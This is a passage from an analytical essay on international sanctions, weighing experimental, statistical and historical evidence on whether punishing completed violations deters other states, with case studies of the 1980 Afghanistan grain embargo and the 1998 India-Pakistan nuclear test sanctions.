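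States that impose sanctions should expect something similar from the target and its friends, as Russia's ban on Western farm products suggests. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) points out that people also punish violations of harmful norms, so punishment doesn't guarantee that the rule behind it is a good one. A coalition's readiness to accept losses to enforce a rule shows that it is attached to the rule, possibly for selfish reasons.

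### What the public wants done to other states

Political scientists have asked whether retributive feelings about criminals carry over to foreign policy. In 2013 Peter Liberman reported that Americans with more retributive attitudes were more likely to support punishing offending states and torturing detained terrorists. This fits the idea that people see foreign governments as wrongdoers who deserve punishment, but it is a correlation between attitudes, and a general liking for toughness could produce both.

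Carlsmith and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which people who favored the death penalty, and gave deterrence as a reason, still favored it after seeing strong evidence that it does not deter. Support for sanctions might similarly survive evidence that they do not work. If so, a government that imposed sanctions with no hope of compliance would not need to mislead its voters about the chances of success, and might find it difficult to lift the sanctions later.

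A survey that only asks people whether they favor sanctions cannot separate these motives. A better survey would describe the same violation to everyone but vary the stated chance that sanctions would change the target's policy. If support barely fell as that chance approached zero, people would have to want something other than compliance. To separate retribution from deterrence, the survey would also need to vary whether other governments were watching. To find out how much people would pay for either, it would need to vary the price of fuel or food at home. Respondents who were told that a sanction was hopeless might still not believe it. To learn whether leaders gain approval by imposing real sanctions, researchers would have to use the statistical record.

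### From individuals to governments

Most participants in these experiments decided alone, within minutes, and with little at stake, whereas governments decide in committees, with advisers who are supposed to ask what a policy will achieve. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), groups acting as third parties punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive. A cabinet may therefore be somewhat less willing than an angry citizen to punish purely for retribution, although it is also accountable to such citizens.

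Joshua Kertzer compared dozens of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people, and reported in 2022 that the two groups usually responded similarly. That is a reason to take the laboratory evidence on motives seriously when studying leaders. When officials say that they are sanctioning a state purely to deter others, the questionnaires from Zurich give us grounds to doubt that deterrence is their only motive, even if they are sincere.

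The experiments are a poorer guide to whether punishment will deter a state. Players in a public goods game are equally strong, so anyone can punish anyone else, and a free rider gains a few dollars at most. A state that has completed a dangerous project has probably gained much more, and is probably too strong for some other states to punish. Players also know the rules and see exactly what each person contributed, whereas governments often argue for years about whether a breach occurred.

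## Statistical studies of sanctions, signals and deterrence

Experimenters can see which players think about cheating and decide against it, while researchers who study governments mostly see the violations that happened and the sanctions that followed. A government that considered a forbidden act and dropped the idea may leave no public record, so researchers can't simply count the violations that sanctions prevented. Some of the main statistical studies don't address this problem, and the others address it in different ways.

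### UN sanctions from 1991 to 2013

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials, coded 23 UN sanctions regimes from 1991 to 2013. It divided them into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the Security Council significantly changed the measures, their target or their purpose. For each episode, coders judged separately how well the sanctions had coerced the target, constrained it and sent a signal. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that the sanctions were effective at coercing 10 percent of the time and at constraining or signaling 27 percent of the time.

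The sanctions did better at the two aims that do not require compliance, which is mildly encouraging for a sender that has given up on it. But they still fell short of those aims in nearly three out of four cases.

The rates also depend heavily on judgment. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) gave success rates for 56 episodes of 13 percent for coercing, 42 percent for constraining and 43 percent for signaling. The signaling rate later dropped to 27 percent, which the addition of seven episodes cannot explain. If 24 of the first 56 episodes were successes and all seven new ones were failures, the rate would still be 38 percent. The researchers had warned that the early figures were provisional, and they presumably reclassified several episodes. With only 63 episodes, reclassifying six changes the rate by almost ten points.

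The three rates also measure success on different scales. A sanction counted as effective at coercing only if it helped bring about most of what the Council demanded, but it counted as effective at constraining if the target's costs rose and the target made minor changes in strategy. The lower rate for coercion may partly reflect the harder test.

The most serious weakness is that the Council never used sanctions alone. In all 56 of the early episodes, it or others also used diplomacy, force, courts or some other measure, and the researchers say the hardest part of their analysis is separating out the contribution of sanctions. The data also include no violations that the Council left unpunished, which would be the natural comparison for testing whether punishment helps.

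### What a signaling score measures

According to the Targeted Sanctions Consortium codebook, coders gave each episode two scores for signaling. The first ran from 1 to 5 and combined how clearly the Council had stated a norm with how far the target was stigmatized. A 3 meant a stated norm and some stigma, a 4 meant strong stigma, and a 5 meant a clearly stated norm and a fully stigmatized or isolated target. The second ran from 0 to 5 and measured how much UN sanctions had contributed to that result. An episode counted as effective if it scored at least 4 on the first scale and at least 3 on the second.

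Suppose the Council clearly condemns a coup and imposes a travel ban on its leaders, but neighboring governments still receive them. The episode might score 3 for the result, and the signal would not count as effective. If the neighbors shunned the leaders mainly because a regional organization had already suspended their country, the result might score 4 but the contribution of UN sanctions only 2, and the signal would still not count as effective.

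Stigma in this sense does not require the target to feel ashamed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that some people whom the Council listed for financing terrorism believed in their cause and felt no shame, but their neighbors avoided them anyway. The measure therefore suits a violator that will never admit it did wrong.

Jones and Portela object that signaling is achieved automatically, because every sanction sends a signal. They see the separate scores as a way to defend sanctions against the charge that they do not work, by finding something they do better than coercion. This is unfair to the coding, because automatic success would have produced a rate close to 100 percent, and the coders did not count most signals as successful. But their worry that extra goals can excuse harmful sanctions still applies under the stricter coding, because a sanction can score well for signaling while ordinary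 people in the target country go hungry.

For completed violations, the more important problem is that the scores do not include whether any other government changed its plans. The codebook has a variable for whether a signal was meant for "global constituencies," but its measure of success concerns the wording of the norm and the standing of the target. A sanction could therefore score 5 even if two more states broke the same rule the following year. Jones and Portela think it is virtually impossible to verify how much a single sanctions regime helps to maintain a norm, and they recommend detailed historical studies of whether sanctions affected decisions in third states. They are probably right about a single case, but with many cases researchers can at least look for a pattern.

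### Nuclear programs that never started

Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller attributes much of this decline to American sanctions, even though they have a poor record against the programs they were imposed on.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. From the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made sanctions on proliferators much more likely, and Washington began to use them regularly. Miller compared states before and after this change, separating those that depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection from those that did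 not. He found that sanctions had been ineffective at halting programs already under way but had deterred states from starting new ones, especially those that depended heavily on the United States.

The same reasoning explains both findings. Leaders who expect sanctions and know they could not withstand them do not start a program. Those who start anyway have mostly decided that they can withstand the sanctions, so imposing them rarely changes their minds. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the cases they can observe are not representative of all the governments that faced the threat.

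Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose twenty states are considering a nuclear program:

| | Dependent on the United States | Not dependent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| States considering a program | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Would start one without a threat | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Start one despite a credible threat | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Give up once sanctioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Imposed sanctions succeeded in one case out of six, but the threat of sanctions also prevented nine programs. None of those nine states would appear in a list of sanctions cases, so someone who looked only at imposed sanctions would conclude that sanctions hardly work.

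Imposed sanctions actually succeed about as rarely as in this example. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb*, the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann reports from the book that sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a program had started. The exceptions also fit the theory. South Korea and Taiwan began their programs before the American laws existed and did not expect to be punished. A government can also give way if the sanctions are heavier than it expected. In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller similarly concluded that a credible threat can stop a running program if the state is dependent and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

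A low success rate against violators is therefore weak evidence that sanctions are useless. But it doesn't show that the threat of sanctions deters, since the rate would also be low if threats deterred nobody. Miller's argument depends on comparing different states and periods.

It also offers only incomplete support for punishing completed violations. American threats could have become credible because Congress had limited the president's discretion, or because other governments saw violators being punished. The laws and the regular use of sanctions began at about the same time, so a comparison of the years before and after cannot easily separate their effects. If the laws were the main cause, any one sanction that had no hope of reversing a violation may have added little. But a law that presidents never applied would presumably have stopped deterring other governments.

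### Other explanations for the decline

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970. Fuhrmann suggests that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's influence. He would like to add a separate variable for the years after 1970, but the two periods overlap so much that it might not be possible to separate their effects statistically. Miller replies that joining the treaty and depending on the United States each reduced the odds that a state would pursue nuclear weapons. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the American laws did not. This is good evidence that the treaty alone was not enough, though six years is a short test, and several of the states that worried Washington most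 had not yet ratified it.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, suggests that nuclear weapons programs may have become rarer because the parts were harder to buy. In the 1970s, exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to restrict sales of sensitive technology. Miller answers that these restrictions would not explain which states stopped starting programs. No state firmly aligned with the United States has begun one since the late 1970s, while several others have. The Soviet Union and the main European exporters also belonged to the group, so its controls should have affected both kinds of states.

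States that depend on the United States may also forgo nuclear weapons because American protection, such as troops on their territory, makes them feel safe enough without them. Comparing dependent states before and after the late 1970s helps to rule out this explanation, because American protection was already in place before 1976, but the value of that protection may have changed over the same years. Some of the decline may also reflect a shortage of candidates, because several of the states that most wanted nuclear weapons had already started developing them.

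The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the policy was as firm as Miller suggests. The United States sent India nuclear fuel under presidential waivers and largely ignored Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. If other states noticed these exceptions, the threat should have deterred them less. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but argues that it was much stronger than before 1964, when American officials had considered helping France acquire nuclear weapons. Both can be right, because an uncertain threat can still deter a state with a great deal to lose.

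The evidence is weakest on what leaders were thinking. Macdonald notes that Miller often infers whether a state believed a threat from whether it complied, although states can comply or refuse for domestic reasons. Miller agrees that he would have liked more internal documents from the governments concerned. Statistics can show that dependent states held back more often, but it takes further evidence to show that sanctions were the reason.

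How much proliferation there was to deter is also disputed. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American intelligence analysts put the chance that India would seek a bomb at better than even. Andrew Coe replies that the United States stopped most other states from acquiring nuclear weapons even after six had them, which suggests that one state's success does not tempt many others. If he is right, punishing a completed violation has less benefit than officials tend to assume. But nobody has seen how the other states would have behaved without American pressure, so that pressure could equally explain why few states followed.

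Two conditions limit how far Miller's finding applies elsewhere. Bell et al. (2023) trace the success of American nonproliferation policy to military, economic and nuclear-industry power, and to a domestic consensus that made American commitments believable over many years. A weaker or more divided sender should expect less success. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller adds that a threat deters only if a state can avoid sanctions by behaving well. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after 1991 but stayed under severe sanctions. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Senders that want to deter others must therefore avoid sanctioning states that keep the rule, even if they dislike those states for other reasons.

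### Whether the next target notices

Miller's data do not show whether punishing one state makes another more cautious. Timothy Peterson came closer to answering this in *Sending a Message* (2013), which examined how states responded to American sanctions threats after a different target had recently defied the United States. They were more likely to give in if the United States had carried out its earlier threat, and less likely if it had backed down.

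This is probably the most useful statistical result for a sender facing a violator that will never comply. The reputation Peterson describes comes from what the sender does to defiant targets, so it does not depend on whether the sanctions change their behavior. Biersteker and van Bergeijk similarly warn that a threat without effective measures to follow it weakens later threats, and they conclude that senders should threaten only sanctions they can impose, monitor and keep up.

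The main weakness of Peterson's study is that the United States did not choose at random which threats to carry out. It may have followed through more often in years when it was strong, angry or undistracted, and later targets may have given in because they could see those conditions. The result also concerns states that had already been threatened, whereas a sender that punishes a completed violation hopes to influence governments that have not yet provoked a threat. Finally, a government can concede a dispute over import rules, for example, much more easily than it can give up a weapon it believes will keep it in power.

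Other research on reputation is less encouraging. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents' military threats before the Second World War and in Cold War crises. He concluded that they looked mainly at the opponent's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Military crises may differ from sanctions, since leaders facing war have strong reasons to study their opponent's forces. But a government considering a violation will surely also consider how much the senders need its trade now, regardless of how they treated another country ten years ago.

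### Approval at home

In *Playing to the Home Crowd?* (2011), Taehee Whang tested whether American presidents benefit at home from sanctions. He compared their approval ratings with their use of sanctions and found that imposing sanctions raised approval. Whang interprets this as a reward for visible leadership in a conflict at a low cost. His finding is some evidence for the domestic objective Barber described, and for the suspicion, raised by the experiments, that voters want wrongdoers punished even if punishment achieves nothing else.

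Whang's finding is hard to interpret because presidents choose when to impose sanctions. They may do it when the public is already angry at a foreign government, and the public may rally behind a president during a crisis whatever he does. Approval is also weak evidence of how people would react to years of higher prices. The finding helps explain why governments impose sanctions that have no chance of working, but it gives no one outside the president's party a reason to welcome them.

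Foreign governments could even learn less from a sanction that is popular in the sender's country than from an unpopular one. In the signaling example from the models, a sender that lost 30 by imposing a sanction proved its commitment, because an indifferent sender would gain only 20 from looking committed. If a president also gains domestic approval worth 15 to him, the net loss falls to 15. An indifferent sender would then impose the sanction too, so onlookers would learn nothing from it.

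### Rare punishment and rare violations

Most of the studies so far begin with sanctions or threats of them. Jennifer Erickson, in *Punishing the Violators?* (2020), began with violations of international norms and asked how often arms embargoes and economic sanctions followed. These measures were rare compared with the number of violations, yet violations remained uncommon. Governments tended to hold back when they valued their relationship with the violator, as the United States did with Pakistan in the 1980s.

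States have let many violations pass, and most governments still keep the rules. This counts against the view that a norm will collapse if a violation is let pass. Some governments do not want to break the rules, some lack the means, and some would be stopped by their own courts and voters. Others follow a rule because they think it is right or because they have always followed it.

Norms may still need some prospect of punishment to survive. In the earlier calculation, ten years of sanctions imposed a loss of 130 on a violator. If a government sees only a 20 percent chance of suffering them, the expected penalty is 26. That would deter a government with 20 to gain from a violation, though not one with 100 to gain, and most governments may have that little to gain from breaking most rules. Selection also matters, because if the threat of sanctions deters the states that senders are most willing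 to punish, the remaining violations will come disproportionately from the senders' friends and from states that can ignore sanctions. Sanctions would then look rare and useless even if they were deterring many other states.

One way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare states that are too valuable to punish with similar states that have reason to fear sanctions. If both groups follow a rule about equally well, the threat of punishment is probably not what sustains it. If the valuable states break the rule more often, the threat matters. The comparison would be hard to do well, because valuable partners may also share the senders' values or face private pressure from them. Private pressure also weakens Erickson's evidence, because a count of embargoes and sanctions leaves out canceled visits and quiet warnings about aid.

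Her findings count strongly against one common argument for punishing completed violations, that the norm will collapse unless the sender acts. A sender that makes this argument has to explain why this violation is more dangerous than the many that went unpunished. It might argue that the rule is new and states are still working out whether anyone takes it seriously, or that the forbidden act is so profitable that many governments would commit it if they thought they could get away with it. Averages across well-established norms would be a poor guide in either case.

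### Coalitions that erode

If several states impose a sanction together, onlookers should expect a heavier penalty, but only if they think the coalition will last. Earlier statistical work had found that, contrary to expectation, sanctions with more international cooperation were less successful. Daniel Drezner compared two explanations for this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). Coalitions might bargain badly with the target because their members want different things, or they might break up because members resume trading with it.

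The evidence favored the second explanation. Coalitions without the support of an international organization tended to erode as members broke their promises. Drezner's result supports the worry that a violator can win back its trading partners one at a time. It also suggests that an organization's support is a partial remedy, since the organization can monitor its members and make it embarrassing for them to leave.

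Organizations may support the sanctions that states already agree on, in which case that agreement contributes to their success. Drezner's data have also been disputed. They came from the collection of cases begun by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, whose first edition listed sanctions as successful in 34 percent of cases. As Jones and Portela recount, Robert Pape argued that in many of these successes the target had not conceded, or had conceded for another reason.

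Drezner was studying coercion. An eroding coalition is less of a problem for a sender that never expected the target to give in, because the target has still suffered for a while. But a coalition that punishes a completed violation to warn others needs them to see it hold together. If it announces ten years of sanctions and half its members leave in the third, a state considering the same act learns that the real penalty is three years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write that Libya exploited such divisions in the 1990s by mobilizing African and Arab governments against UN sanctions, and they advise against sanctions by unstable coalitions.

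### Third states since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to some of the heaviest sanctions rich countries had imposed on a large economy. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions beforehand, and Russia invaded anyway. The invasion is not a completed violation in the full sense, because Russia could withdraw its troops. But many supporters of the sanctions also hoped that other governments, above all China's, would see the consequences of attacking a neighbor.

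Onlookers could have learned from the sanctions because some of the measures were a surprise. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia's foreign minister said that nobody could have predicted it. A government that had expected only symbolic measures should have raised its estimate of the penalty. But European countries kept buying Russian gas for years, which showed onlookers that the senders would spare goods they could not easily replace.

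It is much harder to find out whether any government called off an invasion as a result. Only a few states are in a position to invade a neighbor in any given year, and they differ too much for a comparison like Miller's. China has not invaded Taiwan since 2022, but it had not done so in the decades before either, and it has to consider the American navy as well as American financial sanctions. At least one state was not deterred from sending troops across a border. UN experts reported that Rwandan soldiers fought alongside the rebels who captured the Congolese city of Goma in January 2025. Rwanda's government may have expected that nobody would treat it like Russia, which would fit Erickson's finding that punishment depends on relationships.

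There is better evidence that governments have been preparing for sanctions. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that China had set up an interagency group to study the sanctions on Russia and draw lessons for a conflict over Taiwan. This shows that Chinese leaders take the possibility seriously, which deterrence requires, but also that they are learning how to reduce the harm from sanctions. Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found in 2023 that countries tended to hold more of their reserves in gold after the main issuers of reserve currencies had imposed financial sanctions on them. A foreign government cannot easily freeze gold kept at home. Biersteker and van Bergeijk had similarly warned that a sender known for strong sanctions gives future targets a reason to avoid close trade with it. In Miller's terms, such states are trying to become less dependent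 before anyone threatens them, so a sanction that deters this year may weaken the next threat.

The sanctioning states also wanted to deter other countries from helping Russia. The evidence on this is mixed, but easier to interpret. In March 2022, 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the invasion, yet many of them, including Brazil and Turkey, imposed no sanctions. According to Chinese customs figures, China's trade with Russia grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. In December 2023, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Some Chinese banks became more cautious, and Chinese exports to Russia in March 2024 were lower than a year earlier, though total trade for 2024 still set a record.

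The banks' caution is consistent with the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's preliminary finding that secondary sanctions, which punish outsiders for dealing with a target, were rare but seemed highly effective. Their caution is evidence that outsiders respond to penalties aimed at them. The same banks had kept doing business with Russia after seeing it punished for its invasion.

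## Case histories: Afghanistan, the 1998 nuclear tests and chemical weapons

Statistics can show that governments held back more often once a threat was credible, but not what officials were trying to achieve when they imposed a sanction. Minutes, diaries and speeches can help show this, but they exist for only a few cases. Useful questions for each case are what nobody could undo or expected to undo, what the sender said it wanted, how much the penalty hurt each side, and what the target and other governments did next.

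### Afghanistan, 1980

In late December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed its president and installed another. The killing was irreversible, but the occupation could end, and the last Soviet soldiers left in February 1989. The invasion was therefore not a completed violation. It is relevant here because the United States imposed sanctions without expecting the Soviet Union to comply.

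President Jimmy Carter told his advisers on January 2, 1980, that he was convinced they could not get the Soviets to pull out of Afghanistan, according to minutes printed with the National Security Council's *SCC Meeting on Soviet Forces in Afghanistan*. An early memorandum in the National Security Archive warned against counting on Afghanistan becoming a Soviet Vietnam, because the guerrillas were badly organized and led.

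Carter announced the sanctions two days later in his *Address by President Carter to the Nation*. He canceled 17 million tons of grain that the Soviet Union had ordered, leaving only the 8 million tons a year that a 1975 agreement required the United States to sell. He also stopped licensing exports of high technology, cut back Soviet fishing in American waters and asked the Senate to put off the SALT II arms control treaty. He warned that further aggression would endanger American participation in the Moscow Olympics, and the United States stayed away from the Games that summer.

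Nossal, who argues that a wish to punish is always part of sanctions, examined the public statements of Carter and his officials to see which kind of punishment they intended. He found little sign of compellence. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said that the Soviets would face severe consequences as long as their troops stayed in Afghanistan, but hardly anyone in the administration seriously expected them to leave. A public ultimatum also made it humiliating for Soviet leaders to give in.

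Officials talked much more about deterrence. Carter wrote in his diary on January 3 that there would be more invasions or subversion unless the Soviets recognized that invading Afghanistan had been counterproductive. Nossal doubts that deterrence was the main purpose, because the sanctions were mild and some officials openly questioned whether they would deter anything. Later in January, Carter threatened to use force against any outside power that tried to take control of the Persian Gulf region, which was a far stronger deterrent. Nossal also sees no evidence that Washington wanted to warn smaller states. The United States had responded inconsistently in 1979 when Vietnam invaded Cambodia, China invaded Vietnam and Tanzania invaded Uganda.

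Nossal concludes that retribution was clearly among the motives for the sanctions over Afghanistan. Carter said that the world could not let the Soviet Union act with impunity, and Vance said that the Soviets had made a calculated decision and would have to pay the price for it. Nossal infers from the tone of such remarks that officials would have wanted to hurt the Soviet Union even if it had withdrawn.

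That inference is weaker than it looks, because someone who wanted to deter the next invasion would also call for punishing the Soviets for this one. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher said that the Soviet Union should incur some cost, which Nossal counts as retributive. But Christopher added that he had learned from the 1968 Czechoslovakia crisis that a response must be determined and last a considerable time, which suggests he was thinking about how to make a penalty effective.

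A sentence from Carter's address that Nossal does not quote is better evidence for retribution. Carter said that the world's response must "match the gravity of the Soviet action," and retributivists care about proportion to the wrong. But just before that he had called unopposed aggression a contagious disease, and just afterwards he promised to deter it. The speech therefore supports either motive, depending on which sentence one quotes.

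### What officials said in private

Nossal wrote in 1989, before the government released the minutes of the January 2 meeting. The minutes support his view of compellence but suggest that he underrated deterrence. Carter said that the Soviets would not leave, but he wanted to act anyway because he thought the American response would affect Soviet behavior over the next ten to twenty years. He also wanted to make the Soviets see that the invasion was a major mistake.

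His advisers also considered how the allies would respond. Vance knew that cutting grain sales would be expensive but believed that the allies would otherwise impose no economic penalties. Christopher thought they might refuse to renew large credit agreements if Washington took similarly strong action. The grain embargo was partly a way to get other senders to contribute, a sensible response to second-order free riding.

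Domestic politics came up repeatedly. American dockworkers were about to decide on their own to stop loading grain for the Soviet Union, and the White House counsel thought it better for the president to act than to be coerced by them. Jody Powell, the press secretary, wanted to announce the measures as a package to preserve the impact of presidential leadership. Vice President Walter Mondale said an Olympic boycott could capture the imagination of the American people.

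Retribution is harder to find in the minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, asked which UN body would be best for a "punitive public relations exercise," and several people spoke of retaliation. But when they discussed particular measures, they mostly asked who would join and what the United States would lose. They put off expelling Soviet intelligence officers because the Soviets would expel more valuable Americans in return. They kept the SALT treaty on the Senate's calendar because it served American security. Brzezinski thought that an Olympic boycott by thirty countries would accomplish something, but that the United States should not join one by only three.

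Private minutes are also biased. A note taker chose what to write down, and an official who wants colleagues to adopt a measure has to give a reason that sounds like policy. Carter let reporters know he was personally angry, and he wrote in his memoirs that he had been determined to punish the Soviets. In the Zurich experiment, men who paid for punishments the offender would never discover also rated deterrence well above retribution as their reason. The minutes are better evidence than the speeches because the speakers weren't addressing voters or Moscow, but the minutes still mostly record the reasons officials were willing to give one another.

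The public statements were most misleading about withdrawal. Carter kept calling for it, and in a later statement, *Soviet Intervention in Afghanistan*, he repeated an offer to help find a political solution that included it. Notes to a March 1980 memorandum by Brzezinski show that Carter and most of the intelligence community were skeptical that the Soviets would negotiate such a solution. Hufbauer and Schott took withdrawal to be the goal and scored the sanctions as an outright failure. Scholars who classify sanctions by the sender's announced demands will make this mistake whenever a government demands something it doesn't expect to get.

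David Baldwin offered the main rival to Nossal's reading, seeing the sanctions as an attempt to influence several audiences at once, including the Soviet Union, American allies and other states. In *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, Baldwin (2000) argues that one should ask how effective an instrument is likely to be for each goal and target, at what cost, and compared with what alternatives. By that standard, an embargo that fails to move the target can still be a reasonable choice, for instance if inaction would have looked like acceptance and war was out of the question.

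Nossal replies that a clever analyst can find a rational purpose behind almost any decision afterwards. This is a fair warning about Baldwin's method, but the minutes record the officials stating those purposes themselves, before the decision. On this evidence, Baldwin describes the deliberations better. Nossal may still be right that anger made the officials want to act, since the minutes of a meeting about what to do would be unlikely to show this.

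### What the grain embargo cost

At the January 2 meeting, the secretary of defense said about $5 billion in American export earnings was at stake. Mondale wrote to Carter the next day that there was "something particularly grubby about using food as a weapon" and that the decision could lose him the support of farmers. Carter promised to protect farmers by buying grain and supporting prices, which moved part of the loss to taxpayers.

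The grain embargo hurt the Soviet Union less than Washington had hoped. Carter said he was confident that other exporters would not replace the missing grain, but Argentina refused to cooperate and sold the Soviets large amounts. According to *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications*, Soviet grain imports barely declined. If so, the embargo did poorly even as retribution, because it could well have hurt American farmers more than Soviet officials.

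Nobody knew how long the embargo would last, either. *The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987), a study of this case, found that expectations about an embargo's duration help determine its success. In January 1981, the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* said that the policy would continue indefinitely, or until the Soviets withdrew, or until American officials rescinded it. Brown (2023) argues in *When Signals Matter* that a sanction must include an expectation of what the target should do, unless its only purpose is to punish. Soviet leaders could not tell whether the embargo carried such an expectation or was only meant to punish them.

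Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, after less than sixteen months, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. According to an earlier paper, since declassified and released by the CIA, American farmers would greatly welcome the decision, but the Soviets would draw negative conclusions about American resolve over Afghanistan and Poland.

Some direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about sanctions comes from a Politburo meeting on December 10, 1981, about whether to send troops into Poland to suppress the Solidarity movement. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, argued against it, partly because Western economic and political sanctions would be very burdensome. His concern may reflect the influence on later conduct that Carter had wanted, but he was talking about sanctions that Western governments had prepared over Poland. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to stay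 out, since their army was already at war in Afghanistan and the Polish government was about to impose martial law itself. The penalties of 1980 may have made Andropov take the new threat more seriously, though Reagan's decision to drop the largest of them may have had the opposite effect.

The Soviet Union also found a way to retaliate. In 1984 it and more than a dozen allies boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics.

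### India and Pakistan, 1998

While it was planning to punish the Soviet Union, the Carter administration also decided to ask Congress to exempt Pakistan from the penalties in two laws against nuclear proliferation, so that Pakistan could receive American military and economic aid. This was the last of 26 decisions that Brzezinski (1980) listed after the January 2 meeting in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. Carter thought Pakistan's ruler had promised not to test a nuclear weapon, but Vance told him the promise now covered only the next six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), American aid to Pakistan between 1982 and 1990 depended on presidential waivers.

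India tested five nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan tested six at the end of the month. The tests violated the norm against nuclear testing, though neither state had signed the treaties that forbade it. Nothing could undo the explosions or erase what the scientists had learned. But the two governments had yet to decide whether to test again, build more warheads or put them on missiles, so outside governments could still bargain over those decisions.

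The Glenn Amendment, one of the two laws that Carter had wanted to loosen, set the American penalty in advance. Congress first adopted it in 1977, and the version in force in 1998 dated from 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. If a state that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not recognize as a nuclear power exploded a nuclear device, the United States had to end most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit to that state, and oppose loans to it from international lenders such as the World Bank. American banks could no longer lend to the state's government except to finance food purchases, and exporters could not sell it certain technology.

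The president could briefly delay these penalties but could not waive them after a nuclear test. FindLaw's *U.S. Sanctions on India and Pakistan Following Nuclear Tests* stresses that the law required President Bill Clinton to act. He imposed the sanctions on India on May 13, two days after its first explosions, and on Pakistan on May 30.

In the language of the signaling models, Congress had tied the president's hands, so his response revealed little about how much he cared. A government considering a test did not have to guess whether he would be angry enough to respond, but it did have to guess whether Congress would leave the law unchanged once it began to hurt Americans.

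Pakistan was the first onlooker. Its leaders saw the United States impose the full penalty on India and knew the same law applied to them. Their economy depended on foreign loans much more than India's did. Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test. Pakistan tested anyway, fifteen days after the sanctions on India began.

Punishing India therefore failed to deter Pakistan, the country watching most closely. Pakistan was about as hard to deter as a country could be, because its main enemy had just tested nuclear weapons and Sharif was under great pressure at home to respond. Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism, in which a state copies a violation to defend itself, fits the case well. The failure is much weaker evidence about whether sanctions can deter a country with no such enemy.

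### What Washington wanted from the 1998 sanctions

A State Department fact sheet of June 18, 1998, listed four aims for the sanctions: to send a strong message to would-be nuclear testers, to have the greatest possible influence on India and Pakistan, to target governments rather than people, and to limit the damage to other American interests. The first aim is unusually useful as evidence because governments rarely include a message to third parties in an official list of aims. It is also hard to reconcile with the second and fourth. A lasting penalty sends future testers a stronger message, but to influence India and Pakistan the United States had to be willing to lift sanctions in exchange for concessions, and to limit the damage to its other interests it had to lift them quickly.

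The cost to India was modest. International lenders held up more than $1 billion in loans, but in August India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan came close to defaulting on its debts. It froze foreign currency accounts, which hurt savers who had no part in the decision to test. The US International Trade Commission reported in 1999 that the American sanctions had a fairly small effect on India and a more noticeable one on Pakistan.

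American farmers also noticed the sanctions early, because Pakistan was a major buyer of Pacific Northwest wheat. In July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm exports. Medalia and Rennack (1998) report in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* that Clinton signed a one-year exemption for the financing of food and agricultural exports on July 14, less than seven weeks after Pakistan's first tests.

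In October Congress gave the president authority to waive other sanctions for a year, and he began using it in November. The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) explained this as a response to "positive steps" by both countries. They had declared they would stop testing and spoken of joining the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. In 1999 Congress gave the president authority to remove all the remaining sanctions, according to *India and Pakistan*, a summary of the sanctions then in force.

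President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, shortly after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Pakistan was still under separate sanctions because General Pervez Musharraf had overthrown its elected government in 1999. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reported that Congress voted that October to let the president waive those too.

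### What early relief did to the message

A government considering a test could have learned from the farm exemption, which required nothing of India or Pakistan, that the United States would not keep up a penalty that fell on its own wheat growers. The November waivers offered a different lesson because they at least rewarded restraint, and a target has no reason to show restraint if the sender never rewards it. But India had announced a moratorium on testing within weeks of its tests, saying that it had the data it needed, so Washington may have rewarded restraint that India would have shown anyway. Neither country ever signed the test ban treaty, and the US Senate itself rejected it in October 1999.

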